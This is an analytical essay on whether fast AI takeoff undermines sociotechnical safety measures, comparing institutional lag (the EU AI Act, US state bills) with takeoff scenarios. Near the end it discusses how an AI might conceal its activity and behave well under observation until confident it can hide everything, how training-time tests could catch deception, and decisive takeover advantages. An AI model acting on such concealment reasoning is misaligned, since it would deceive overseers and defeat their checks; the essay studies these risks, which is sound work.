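# Takeoff speed and the value of sociotechnical AI safety

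## What are sociotechnical AI safety and takeoff speed, and how are they connected?

Sociotechnical AI safety is work that reduces the risks of artificial intelligence by changing the people, organisations, rules and incentives around AI systems as well as the systems themselves. It includes laws, audits, company governance and public consultation. Technical AI safety is work on the AI system itself, such as training it to follow its developers' intentions, testing it, or studying its internals to learn how it reaches answers. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability, and researchers disagree widely about how long it would last.

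Takeoff speed matters to sociotechnical AI safety because it affects how much time institutions have to adapt. Legislatures, courts and professions usually take years to change how they work, while some researchers expect AI to go from human to far superhuman ability in months. If those researchers are right, new rules could come after the harm they are meant to prevent. This reasoning easily leads to the view that the value of sociotechnical safety depends on a slow takeoff.

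### What "sociotechnical" means

The word "sociotechnical" comes from a study of coal mining. Chen and Metcalf (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, trace it to the Tavistock Institute, which a group of British sociologists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. The owner of a large mine, an early client, had installed machinery that should have raised output per worker substantially, but the workers hated it and slowed down. When the researchers interviewed them, they found that the miners had taken pride in the old system and competed with one another under it. They had worked in small, stable teams, each paid by the weight of coal from its own tunnel, and the new machines broke up those teams because they needed many workers at once. The researchers concluded that they had to study the machinery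 and the teams as one unit, and they coined the term "socio-technical system" for it.

Chen and Metcalf apply the idea to AI using the example of SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to help clinicians spot sepsis, which is often fatal and hard to diagnose. Its designers modelled physicians' diagnostic skill but did not consider that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of running the program and interpreting its output. The program became useful only because these staff improvised changes to hospital routine, and testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the need for them.

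The best-known statement of the sociotechnical position in AI safety is *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), a short piece in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. At the time, large AI companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and the British government had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. This approach still includes technical work. According to Valenzuela and Harding's (2024) summary, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Lazar said at a Stanford workshop in November 2023 that the best hope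 was to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

The same workshop produced a good example of how the two kinds of work overlap. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had proved a result about an agent who cares about several independent things, can measure only some of them, and sets a machine to maximise those. Under mild assumptions, the machine eventually drains value from everything unmeasured, until the outcome is arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards. Hadfield-Menell then applied the result to many people who each care about one thing. If the objective omits one person's concern, the optimiser eventually makes that person worse off. This turns a theorem from technical safety into an argument for public participation. Some audience members doubted how well the formal details apply to real systems, since there might be ways to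 avoid the conclusion if the concerns are not independent.

### Where it parts from technical safety

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), who come to AI from the study of industrial disasters, draw the contrast more sharply than most in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Their list of technically scoped methods includes alignment (training a model towards the behaviour its developers want), benchmarks, red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), output filters and interpretability research. They argue that these methods all improve components, but that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because the danger lies in how the parts, the staff and the incentives interact. Their aviation example is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem and argued to regulators that its good performance in a military tanker was enough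 evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, nobody told the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

Dobbe (2025) makes the same point in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* by defining safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisational aims, so nobody can establish safety by inspecting a model alone.

The label "sociotechnical" is a poor guide, though. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, include interpretability and the testing of reward models (the programs that score an AI's answers during training) alongside liability law and citizens' assemblies. A survey, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), counts 32 papers that treat alignment as a set of safety constraints, which often means getting a model to refuse harmful requests even when users try to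 trick it. Most people would call that technical work. Takeoff speed matters most for measures that have to pass through an institution before they do any good, such as a liability statute, which needs a legislature and then usually a court, whereas a developer can ship a better refusal filter with the next model.

### The measures

Governments impose the heaviest constraints on developers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists capability thresholds, licensing, mandatory evaluations and incident reporting, which set conditions a developer must meet before it builds something more capable. Liability law makes someone pay after harm occurs. Curtis and colleagues want it to set requirements in advance as well, defining what a developer must do to limit its liability. They also want monitoring afterwards, with audit logs and watermarks to help establish who caused what. Standards turn general duties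 into specifications, and in writing them the technical framing has tended to prevail over the sociotechnical one. Chen and Metcalf recount that during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, a parliamentary proposal would have required standards to take account of democratic and sociotechnical aspects of AI systems. The proposal failed, and the final text refers to "technical standards".

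Curtis and colleagues propose that outside auditors check developers' own evaluations. Kroll and colleagues criticize audits that look only at the model, and count them among the rituals whose link to safety nobody has validated. They would change the company by giving safety staff senior posts, examining near misses honestly, and rewarding "curmudgeons", by whom they mean pathologically critical thinkers. Curtis and colleagues also propose a legal defence fund for whistleblowers and protection for disclosing serious harms that no law yet forbids, because most AI companies largely regulate themselves and an employee who sees something dangerous may have no broken law to report.

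Professional norms are harder to define. They include investigating accidents as failures of a whole system, which requires record-keeping set up beforehand. Public participation, the measure people most often dismiss as decoration, has been tested in at least one controlled comparison. Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model, then trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. Valenzuela and Harding report that the two performed identically and that the public's model showed slightly less bias. This is a small gain on a present-day problem, but it shows that a model can be trained on rules written by outsiders without performing worse.

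### Takeoff and superhuman agents

The idea of takeoff goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

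His argument leaves takeoff speed open, since that depends on how long each round of redesign takes and how much improvement it brings. A round might need months of computing or only a few hours, and if people review the results, it takes at least as long as their review.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made takeoff speed a topic in its own right in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished slow takeoffs, which last decades or centuries, from moderate ones, which last months or years, and fast ones, which last minutes to days. He thought the speed would largely determine how people could respond, since a slow takeoff would leave good opportunities for politics to adapt and a fast one almost none. The terms have since shifted in meaning. Much of the present worry concerns a takeoff of months, which counts as fast in current debate but would have been moderate for Bostrom, while the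 AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles.

The kind of system a takeoff produces also matters. A superhuman agent is an AI system that acts towards goals over long periods and outperforms the best humans at most mental work. This is a slightly lower bar than Bostrom's "superintelligence", which Fitch describes in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Part of the danger is that an agent acts on its own conclusions. When a system only answers questions, a person decides what to do with the answer, and laws and employers can constrain that person.

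### The argument from speed

David Krueger, an AI researcher and a co-author of the research agenda, connects the two subjects in a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He imagines everybody waking up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Existing governance and norms could hardly be sufficient, he argues, because many people would immediately start exploiting flaws that they are now too limited to find. The thought experiment stands in for AI that does exactly what each user wants, so the problem arises even if technical safety succeeds. Krueger allows that people may manage to adapt their norms if the change is smooth enough.

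Spelled out, the worry becomes an argument in five steps:

1. Sociotechnical measures act through institutions.
2. Institutions need years to adapt.
3. In a fast takeoff, danger follows its first clear signs within months.
4. The measures then come too late.
5. So their value against superhuman agents rises and falls with the chance of a slow takeoff.

The first three are premises, and the fourth is an inference about timing. Institutional lag is the time from the first clear sign of a danger to a working rule or practice against it. Lead time is the time from the same sign to the danger itself. The measures come too late if the lag is longer than the lead time.

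Each premise has some support. Dobbe observes that safety norms and standards for new technologies have often taken many decades to mature. The general tendency of technology to outpace its governance is called the pacing problem, and *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) predicts that faster scientific progress will worsen it. On the third and fourth premises, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures among the things that might lag behind rapidly accelerating AI, and adds that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time for both technical and social safeguards.

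A fast takeoff leaves less time for technical work as well as sociotechnical work. The argument therefore supports moving money from sociotechnical to technical work only if technical measures lose less of their value in a fast takeoff than institutional ones do, and none of its five steps establishes that.

A line of arithmetic shows where the fifth step gets its force. Let *p* be the chance of a slow takeoff, *S* the value of sociotechnical work if takeoff is slow, and *F* its value if takeoff is fast. The expected value is

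*V* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

Step 4 amounts to setting *F* to zero, which leaves *V* = *pS*. Someone who then lowers their estimate of *p* from 0.6 to 0.2 should value the work at a third of what they did before. If *F* is half of *S*, the same change lowers the value by only a quarter. The direction of step 5 holds as long as *S* is larger than *F*, but how much it should affect anyone's plans depends on the size of *F*, which is simply assumed.

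It also treats *p* as something institutions can react to but not change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers regulation that would slow the fastest period of development to give decision-makers more time, though it would probably need international agreement to work. If such regulation is feasible, some sociotechnical work raises *p*, and the value of that work no longer follows from *p* in the simple way step 5 describes.

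In debates about AI risk, a crux is a claim you could not change your mind about without also changing your mind about the conclusion. Takeoff speed is a crux for sociotechnical safety if all the premises hold, but each can fail separately. Some measures may need only a few people inside one company, or a power that a regulator already has, so the years in premise 2 would not apply to them. Clear signs may come well before takeoff begins, which would lengthen the lead time in premise 3. A measure already in place when the first sign appears has no lag.

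Many advocates also value sociotechnical work because it addresses present harms, and takeoff speed does not affect that value. Kroll and colleagues, for example, cite a healthcare model that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for illness.

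## How long do laws and norms take to catch up with a technology?

The argument from speed rests on the premise that institutions need years to adapt. Legal scholars were collecting evidence for this long before chatbots. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the pacing problem in a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert.

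He gives two causes. One is that legislators often write laws that assume conditions will not change. In 1990 the US Congress tied a scale of anti-smog requirements to the existing ozone limit, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. The agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed. The other cause is that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. Legislatures deal with few issues in a session and often need a crisis before they act. Agencies must produce more and more analysis for their rules to survive a court challenge, a process scholars call ossification. Courts follow precedent and can spend years on one case. When an appeals court reviewed Microsoft's alleged anticompetitive conduct in 2001, six years after it took place, the judges remarked that six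 years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

The longest lag Marchant describes is in food regulation. In 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost all food contained traces of some carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could do that. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after the ban.

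Cases like these show that long lags happen, but not how common they are. Marchant calls his examples anecdotal, and much of the rest of his evidence consists of experts in various fields saying that the law is behind. Few people write about laws that arrive on time, so such cases are easy to miss. The Delaney Clause also illustrates a different failure, because it was a strict rule that outlasted the science behind it rather than a delay that left people unprotected.

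### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a quick legislature would face a second difficulty, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog. Once people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

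Regulators have done better since 1980 than this suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, sorts the successes by what made them possible. In most of them the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that regulators know how to measure and limit. Regulators lost the early fights over car emissions, and millions of dirty cars reached the road before the controls caught up. Regulation of nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded for other reasons. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and designers could add several layers of protection.

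The article's hard cases include newly discovered causes of harm and capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined. A superhuman agent fits that description much better than car exhaust does. As with the reactor, it would help that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. But the article counts late control as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. A city can clean its air after twenty bad years, but if a superhuman agent escaped human control, nobody might be in a position to try again.

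A fast takeoff would also alter the dilemma by changing what makes late control difficult. Products usually become entrenched over years, as people build businesses and habits around them, and a takeoff of months might leave little time for that. The obstacle would then be the agent's ability to resist control, or the advantage its owners had gained over everyone else.

### Six stages, and the European Union's dates

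Institutional lag is easier to examine in stages. Someone has to notice the danger, enough people have to agree that it needs a rule, and officials have to draft one. A legislature then passes the rule, and a regulator hires people to apply it and enforces it against companies that resist. The history of the EU's AI Act provides dates for most of these stages.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 as a law about systems built for specific purposes. Tekla Emborg points out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI, the kind of model that underlies chatbots and that people can use for many tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal. Negotiators were still arguing about the most advanced models in the last weeks of talks, in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and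 duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began a year later.

The Commission's power to enforce those duties started on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Days before the start, the unit that would do the evaluating had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In late November the Commission was still requesting information, including from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the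 market. The letter complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to check.

Other parts of the Act are further behind. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, should have applied from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The official reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), were that the technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up national authorities. Germany, for example, had its enforcement framework in place by November 2026. So even after the legislature had passed the Act, missing standards and authorities delayed the main group of high-risk duties by sixteen months.

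The table below counts months from the April 2021 proposal. It also shows how many times some measure of AI capability, such as the length of task a system can complete, would double in that time if it doubled every seven months or every four.

| Milestone | Months since proposal | Doublings at seven months | Doublings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in force, August 2024 | 39 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
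| Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 51 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| Power to enforce those duties, August 2026 | 63 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| High-risk uses, December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| High-risk AI inside products, August 2028 | 87 | 12.4 | 21.8 |

In the third row, if AI could complete one-minute tasks when the Commission made its proposal, nine doublings would multiply that length by 512, to about eight and a half hours. Nearly sixteen doublings would multiply it by about 55,000, to more than 900 hours, or five months of full-time work. This is only an illustration, since the real rate changed over the period.

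The starting point is also debatable, because lag runs from the first clear sign of a danger and the 2021 proposal was not a response to general-purpose models. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives 44 months, or about six doublings at the slower rate and eleven at the faster. The count should arguably be longer, because a rule is not yet working if the regulator has the power to enforce it but has only sent questions.

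Whether a law becomes obsolete depends on its wording as well as on the number of doublings since it was written. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks still applies to a model hundreds of times more capable than those its drafters had seen, but a list of specific uses may not cover the new model, as happened with the Commission's first draft.

The EU can move faster when it wants to. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was law by 27 July 2026. Along with the postponements, it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the proposal. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta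 about such apps on their services. It probably helped that the harm was easy to see and that the EU was amending an existing Act whose penalties and regulators were already decided. A rule against loss of control over AI would have few of these advantages unless someone had already done the groundwork.

### American states and Congress

States have led on AI legislation in the United States. California legislators introduced SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a law for the largest models, in February 2024. It would have required safety plans, a means of shutting a model down, and outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it took effect in January 2026. California therefore took about 23 months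 to go from its first bill to a law in force, but that law dropped the audit and shutdown requirements. Its drafters could also draw on the debate over SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law for advanced AI models, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Audits under Illinois' SB 315 start in 2028.

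The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Most of the bills were probably about narrower matters than frontier models, but the ratio gives some idea of how many bills never become law. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect, with a law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC said the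 rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Congress has not yet agreed on how to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers that month. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) read the result as a mandate to act on AI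 but found it unclear what form the action would take.

As of early December there was no comprehensive federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, on a proposal to suspend state rules for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." By the table, three years is five or nine doublings. California's 23 months is three to six doublings, which is much faster than Brussels but still far too slow for a takeoff that lasts months.

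### Is the law always too slow?

All these dates measure how long it takes to make a new statute, but much existing law already applies to AI. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection powers, product recalls and existing case law. Negligence and product liability do not depend on which technology caused an injury. If an AI system defames someone or crashes a car, a court can ask the usual questions about defects, warnings and reasonable care without waiting for a legislature.

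These laws went through the first four stages long ago, so they are an exception to the claim that institutions need years, but rulings under them are still slow. Marchant's Microsoft case is one example, and he mentions another in a footnote. Some people asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared that it might destroy the Earth. The court quickly refused an interim order, which it could do without settling the science, but a spokesperson said that a decision on the merits could take several years.

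Liability can still influence a company before any court rules, because its lawyers expect a ruling. This works for harms the company would survive and have to pay for. A developer has little reason to fear damages for a catastrophe if they would far exceed what it could pay, or if no functioning courts would remain to award them. Liability therefore gives developers more reason to prevent accidents that might come before a takeoff than to prevent the worst outcome of one.

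Soft law, meaning rules without the force of statute, can also arrive sooner. Marchant describes "cooperative" regulation, in which an industry largely regulates itself under an agency's supervision, and the Dutch system of voluntary environmental agreements between companies, government and campaign groups. These arrangements skip the formal procedures that slow an agency down, but skipping them also gives the public less say. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how a company can meet the Act's duties, is similar. Experts began drafting it in the autumn of 2024, and the Commission published it about nine months later, in July 2025. But the code followed three years of legislation, and companies had a reason to sign it because the Act backed it.

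Emborg suggests a compromise in which the legislature delegates to the Commission the power to amend parts of a law. Changes then take effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. She accepts that this reduces democratic legitimacy somewhat, because elected bodies no longer have to approve each change.

Norms are harder to date than laws. Dobbe's many decades are only a rough figure, and a single company can adopt a practice long before its whole profession expects it. Standards don't necessarily move faster than legislation. In the case of the postponed high-risk rules, the legislature finished first and had to wait for the standards.

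### The case for waiting

Some scholars think that hurried law does more harm than late law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds that from the printing press to the chatbot, people have marveled at new inventions, then feared them, then passed laws about them. He thinks these laws usually go wrong because lawmakers cannot know enough. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the relevant knowledge is scattered among the people who build and use a technology, and that much of it does not exist yet. The largest companies also tend to shape the rules meant for them, and mistakes then persist because established rules are hard to change.

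His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish people who broke into government and other sensitive computers. By 1996, amendments had extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet and allowed private lawsuits. The Act also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once office computers were common, prosecutors and employers could argue that an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy had broken a federal anti-hacking law. Lower courts disagreed for decades about how broadly to read the phrase, until the Supreme Court adopted the narrower reading in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

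Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should rely on general principles such as reasonable care and let courts apply them to new facts. The story supports his point about broad statutes but fits his remedy less well, because the courts took 25 years after the amendment to correct the problem. He could fairly reply that the legislature made the mistake, but the courts were still slow to fix it.

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), which he wrote with Kevin Frazier, criticises two frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, for using the amount of computing used to train a model as a stand-in for its danger. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, so a rule meant for a few extreme cases ends up covering ordinary ones. The paper also warns that one large state can set rules for the whole country. For example, California's flammability rule for furniture became in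 effect a national standard and spread flame retardants that may be toxic.

Rinehart's argument for waiting comes from finance, where a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Similarly, a regulator that waits can still act the next year with better information, whereas a bad rule is hard to withdraw. Marchant, who mostly worries about laws lagging behind technology, agrees that waiting is sometimes right. In 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology because its direction and risks were so uncertain.

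I would find this persuasive for most products. But an option is valuable only while it can still be used, and a fast takeoff could end this one without notice. Dickinson wants legal restrictions to follow demonstrated harm. That is tolerable when the first harm is a defamatory chatbot, but much less so when it might be the loss of control over a superhuman agent. Rinehart answers in a single sentence that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Detection helps only if someone can act between the alarm and the harm. That requires the lead time to exceed the lag, and the argument from speed is that it won't.

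Dickinson and Frazier make an exception for truly novel, systemic risks, where they would accept narrow, temporary statutes to fill specific gaps. A superhuman agent is a very clear example of such a risk. They want these statutes to include a retrospective review, a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless the legislature renews it, and a sunrise clause, under which it takes effect only once the regulator can enforce it. The sunset clause would do little harm in a fast takeoff, because the danger would arrive well before the expiry date. The sunrise clause could do serious harm by delaying enforcement. Under a strict version, a regulator with 36 evaluators might have had to wait for its powers until it had hired more.

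## Which defeats institutions, sudden jumps or sheer speed?

Whether a lag of two or three years is too long depends on which of three things "fast takeoff" means. Capability might jump, so that one system is far ahead of everything before it. It might grow smoothly but so quickly that one year brings as much progress as ten used to. Or it might build up inside a company for months before anyone outside notices. Any of these can happen without the others, and a law that would work for a jump could still fail if progress were very fast or hidden.

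### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Christiano proposed one of the most common definitions in 2018, which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists this next to Bostrom's scale and adds that Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Christiano's definition describes what happens before the fastest part of the takeoff, whereas Bostrom's terms describe how long the takeoff lasts.

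"Slow" is misleading here. At 3% annual growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. If the first one-year doubling came straight afterwards, the world economy would be four times its original size after five years, and the takeoff would still count as slow. A law proposed on the first day of such a takeoff would become enforceable three months after the economy had quadrupled, if it needed the same 63 months as the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

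In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano is mainly concerned with the order of events. He expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds the most powerful ones, and thinks his opponents expect weak AI to be much less useful than that. If he is right, lawmakers will at least know that something enormous is happening, but they may still not have time to do much about it.

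Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the definition in an online exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a fast takeoff, thought that growth would most likely stay at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI killed everyone within seconds, so the world would never go through a four-year doubling. He accepted that some measure of progress is always smooth, but denied that this helps. He argued that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but did not produce most of a reactor's power.

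### Continuous and fast at once

A technology can progress smoothly and still change quickly. Generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes images and another is trained to spot the fakes, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each paper made small improvements to the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt far ahead of the others.

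Tom Davidson's model of takeoff has the same shape. In a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expects this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had previously called this kind of takeoff slow. He now compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where the height barely changes from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

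Continuity does guarantee that there will be intermediate systems. In *Continuity Assumptions*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explains why this matters with two drawings of a cliff, one a true step and the other a very steep slope that only looks like a step from a distance. Somewhere on the slope are systems that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a model during training on tasks that would reveal deception. If its ability to deceive grows continuously, the model cannot go from hopeless at it to undetectable in a single training step, so the developers can see the score rising and slow down or stop. After a true jump, it would probably be too late to do either.

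One commenter asked whether this would matter in practice if a system went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit thought it would, because the developer controls the training run and can stop it if oversight is quick enough. The commenter expected a takeoff of a year or two, and thought people would waste that time because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. Thirty years, the commenter said, would be "a different game". Another commenter thought a continuous change is equivalent to a jump if it happens faster than people can observe it, decide what to do and act.

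That last remark also explains why Kulveit and his critic can both be right. An automatic test that halts training can act within minutes, and a company's board might act within days, but a legislature takes at least months. A smooth rise over 24 hours is slow enough for the test to catch, but a legislature could no more respond to it in time than to a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky's argument about concealment is a more serious objection to relying on the test. Suppose that an AI can hide 95% of its activity from its operators. If it has goals that they would reject, it has good reason to behave well and wait, because they would probably catch it misbehaving. Once it is confident that it can hide everything, it has a reason to act. Its ability to hide may have grown only slightly, perhaps within two hours, but its behaviour has changed completely. So capability can rise continuously without a continuous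 rise in visible misbehaviour. Christiano's side can reply that some systems will misjudge their abilities and fail in public. This is plausible, especially for weaker systems, but hard to count on.

Smooth progress can also concentrate power. Nations that could make rifles had a large advantage over those that could not, even though rifles improved gradually over decades. Kokotajlo (2019) applied this reasoning to AI in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, in which a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough for one group to take over the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of his key arguments importantly flawed and offered an improved version, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, a company or state could become too powerful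 for institutions to restrain without any jump in the technology.

### When outsiders see it

Lawmakers mostly judge AI by its effects, which can arrive much later than the capability. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. On what she calls the classic fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Then inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chips. That takes longer and leaves more visible traces, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra adds that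 AI's cognitive ability would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout, and that she chose physical technology because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

World output could be a late signal for a simpler reason. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and triples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth is 3.2% in the first year, 3.6% in the second, 4.7% in the third and 7.8% in the fourth, then 16%, 37% and 78% in the next three. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but a finance ministry looking only at total output would have little reason for alarm until the fourth year.

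Governments could look at better indicators than output. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between AI's capability, its deployment and the transformation of society. They regard how far AI automates AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and say the leading companies are best placed to track it. But those companies may be reluctant to measure or share it because of competitors and regulators, so outsiders might not see it.

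### A condition for being in time

These three features of a takeoff all affect how much time institutions have, and a short formula can combine them. Let *M* be the number of times that capability doubles between the first clear sign of a danger and the danger itself. Let *D* be the doubling time in months, *V* the delay in months before outsiders see the sign, and *L* the institutional lag, counted here from the day they see it. The lead time is *M* × *D*, and outsiders lose *V* months of it. Institutions are therefore in time if

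*M* × *D* − *V* ≥ *L*.

The table sets *L* at 36 months, between California's 23 months and the EU's 44, both counted from ChatGPT's release. The other numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Takeoff | *M* | *D* | Months available if *V* = 0 | Months available if *V* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, doubling every 4 months | 6 | 4 | 24, too late | 18, too late |
| Continuous, doubling every 7 months | 6 | 7 | 42, in time | 36, only just in time |
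| Continuous, doubling every 12 months | 6 | 12 | 72, in time | 66, in time |
| Doubling every 12 months, with a jump that uses up 4 doublings | 2 | 12 | 24, too late | 18, too late |

The first row has no jump, and institutions still fall a year short. In the last row, the underlying trend is three times slower, but the jump leaves them just as little time. So either speed or a jump can defeat institutions on its own. A six-month delay matters most in the middle case, where it removes the whole margin.

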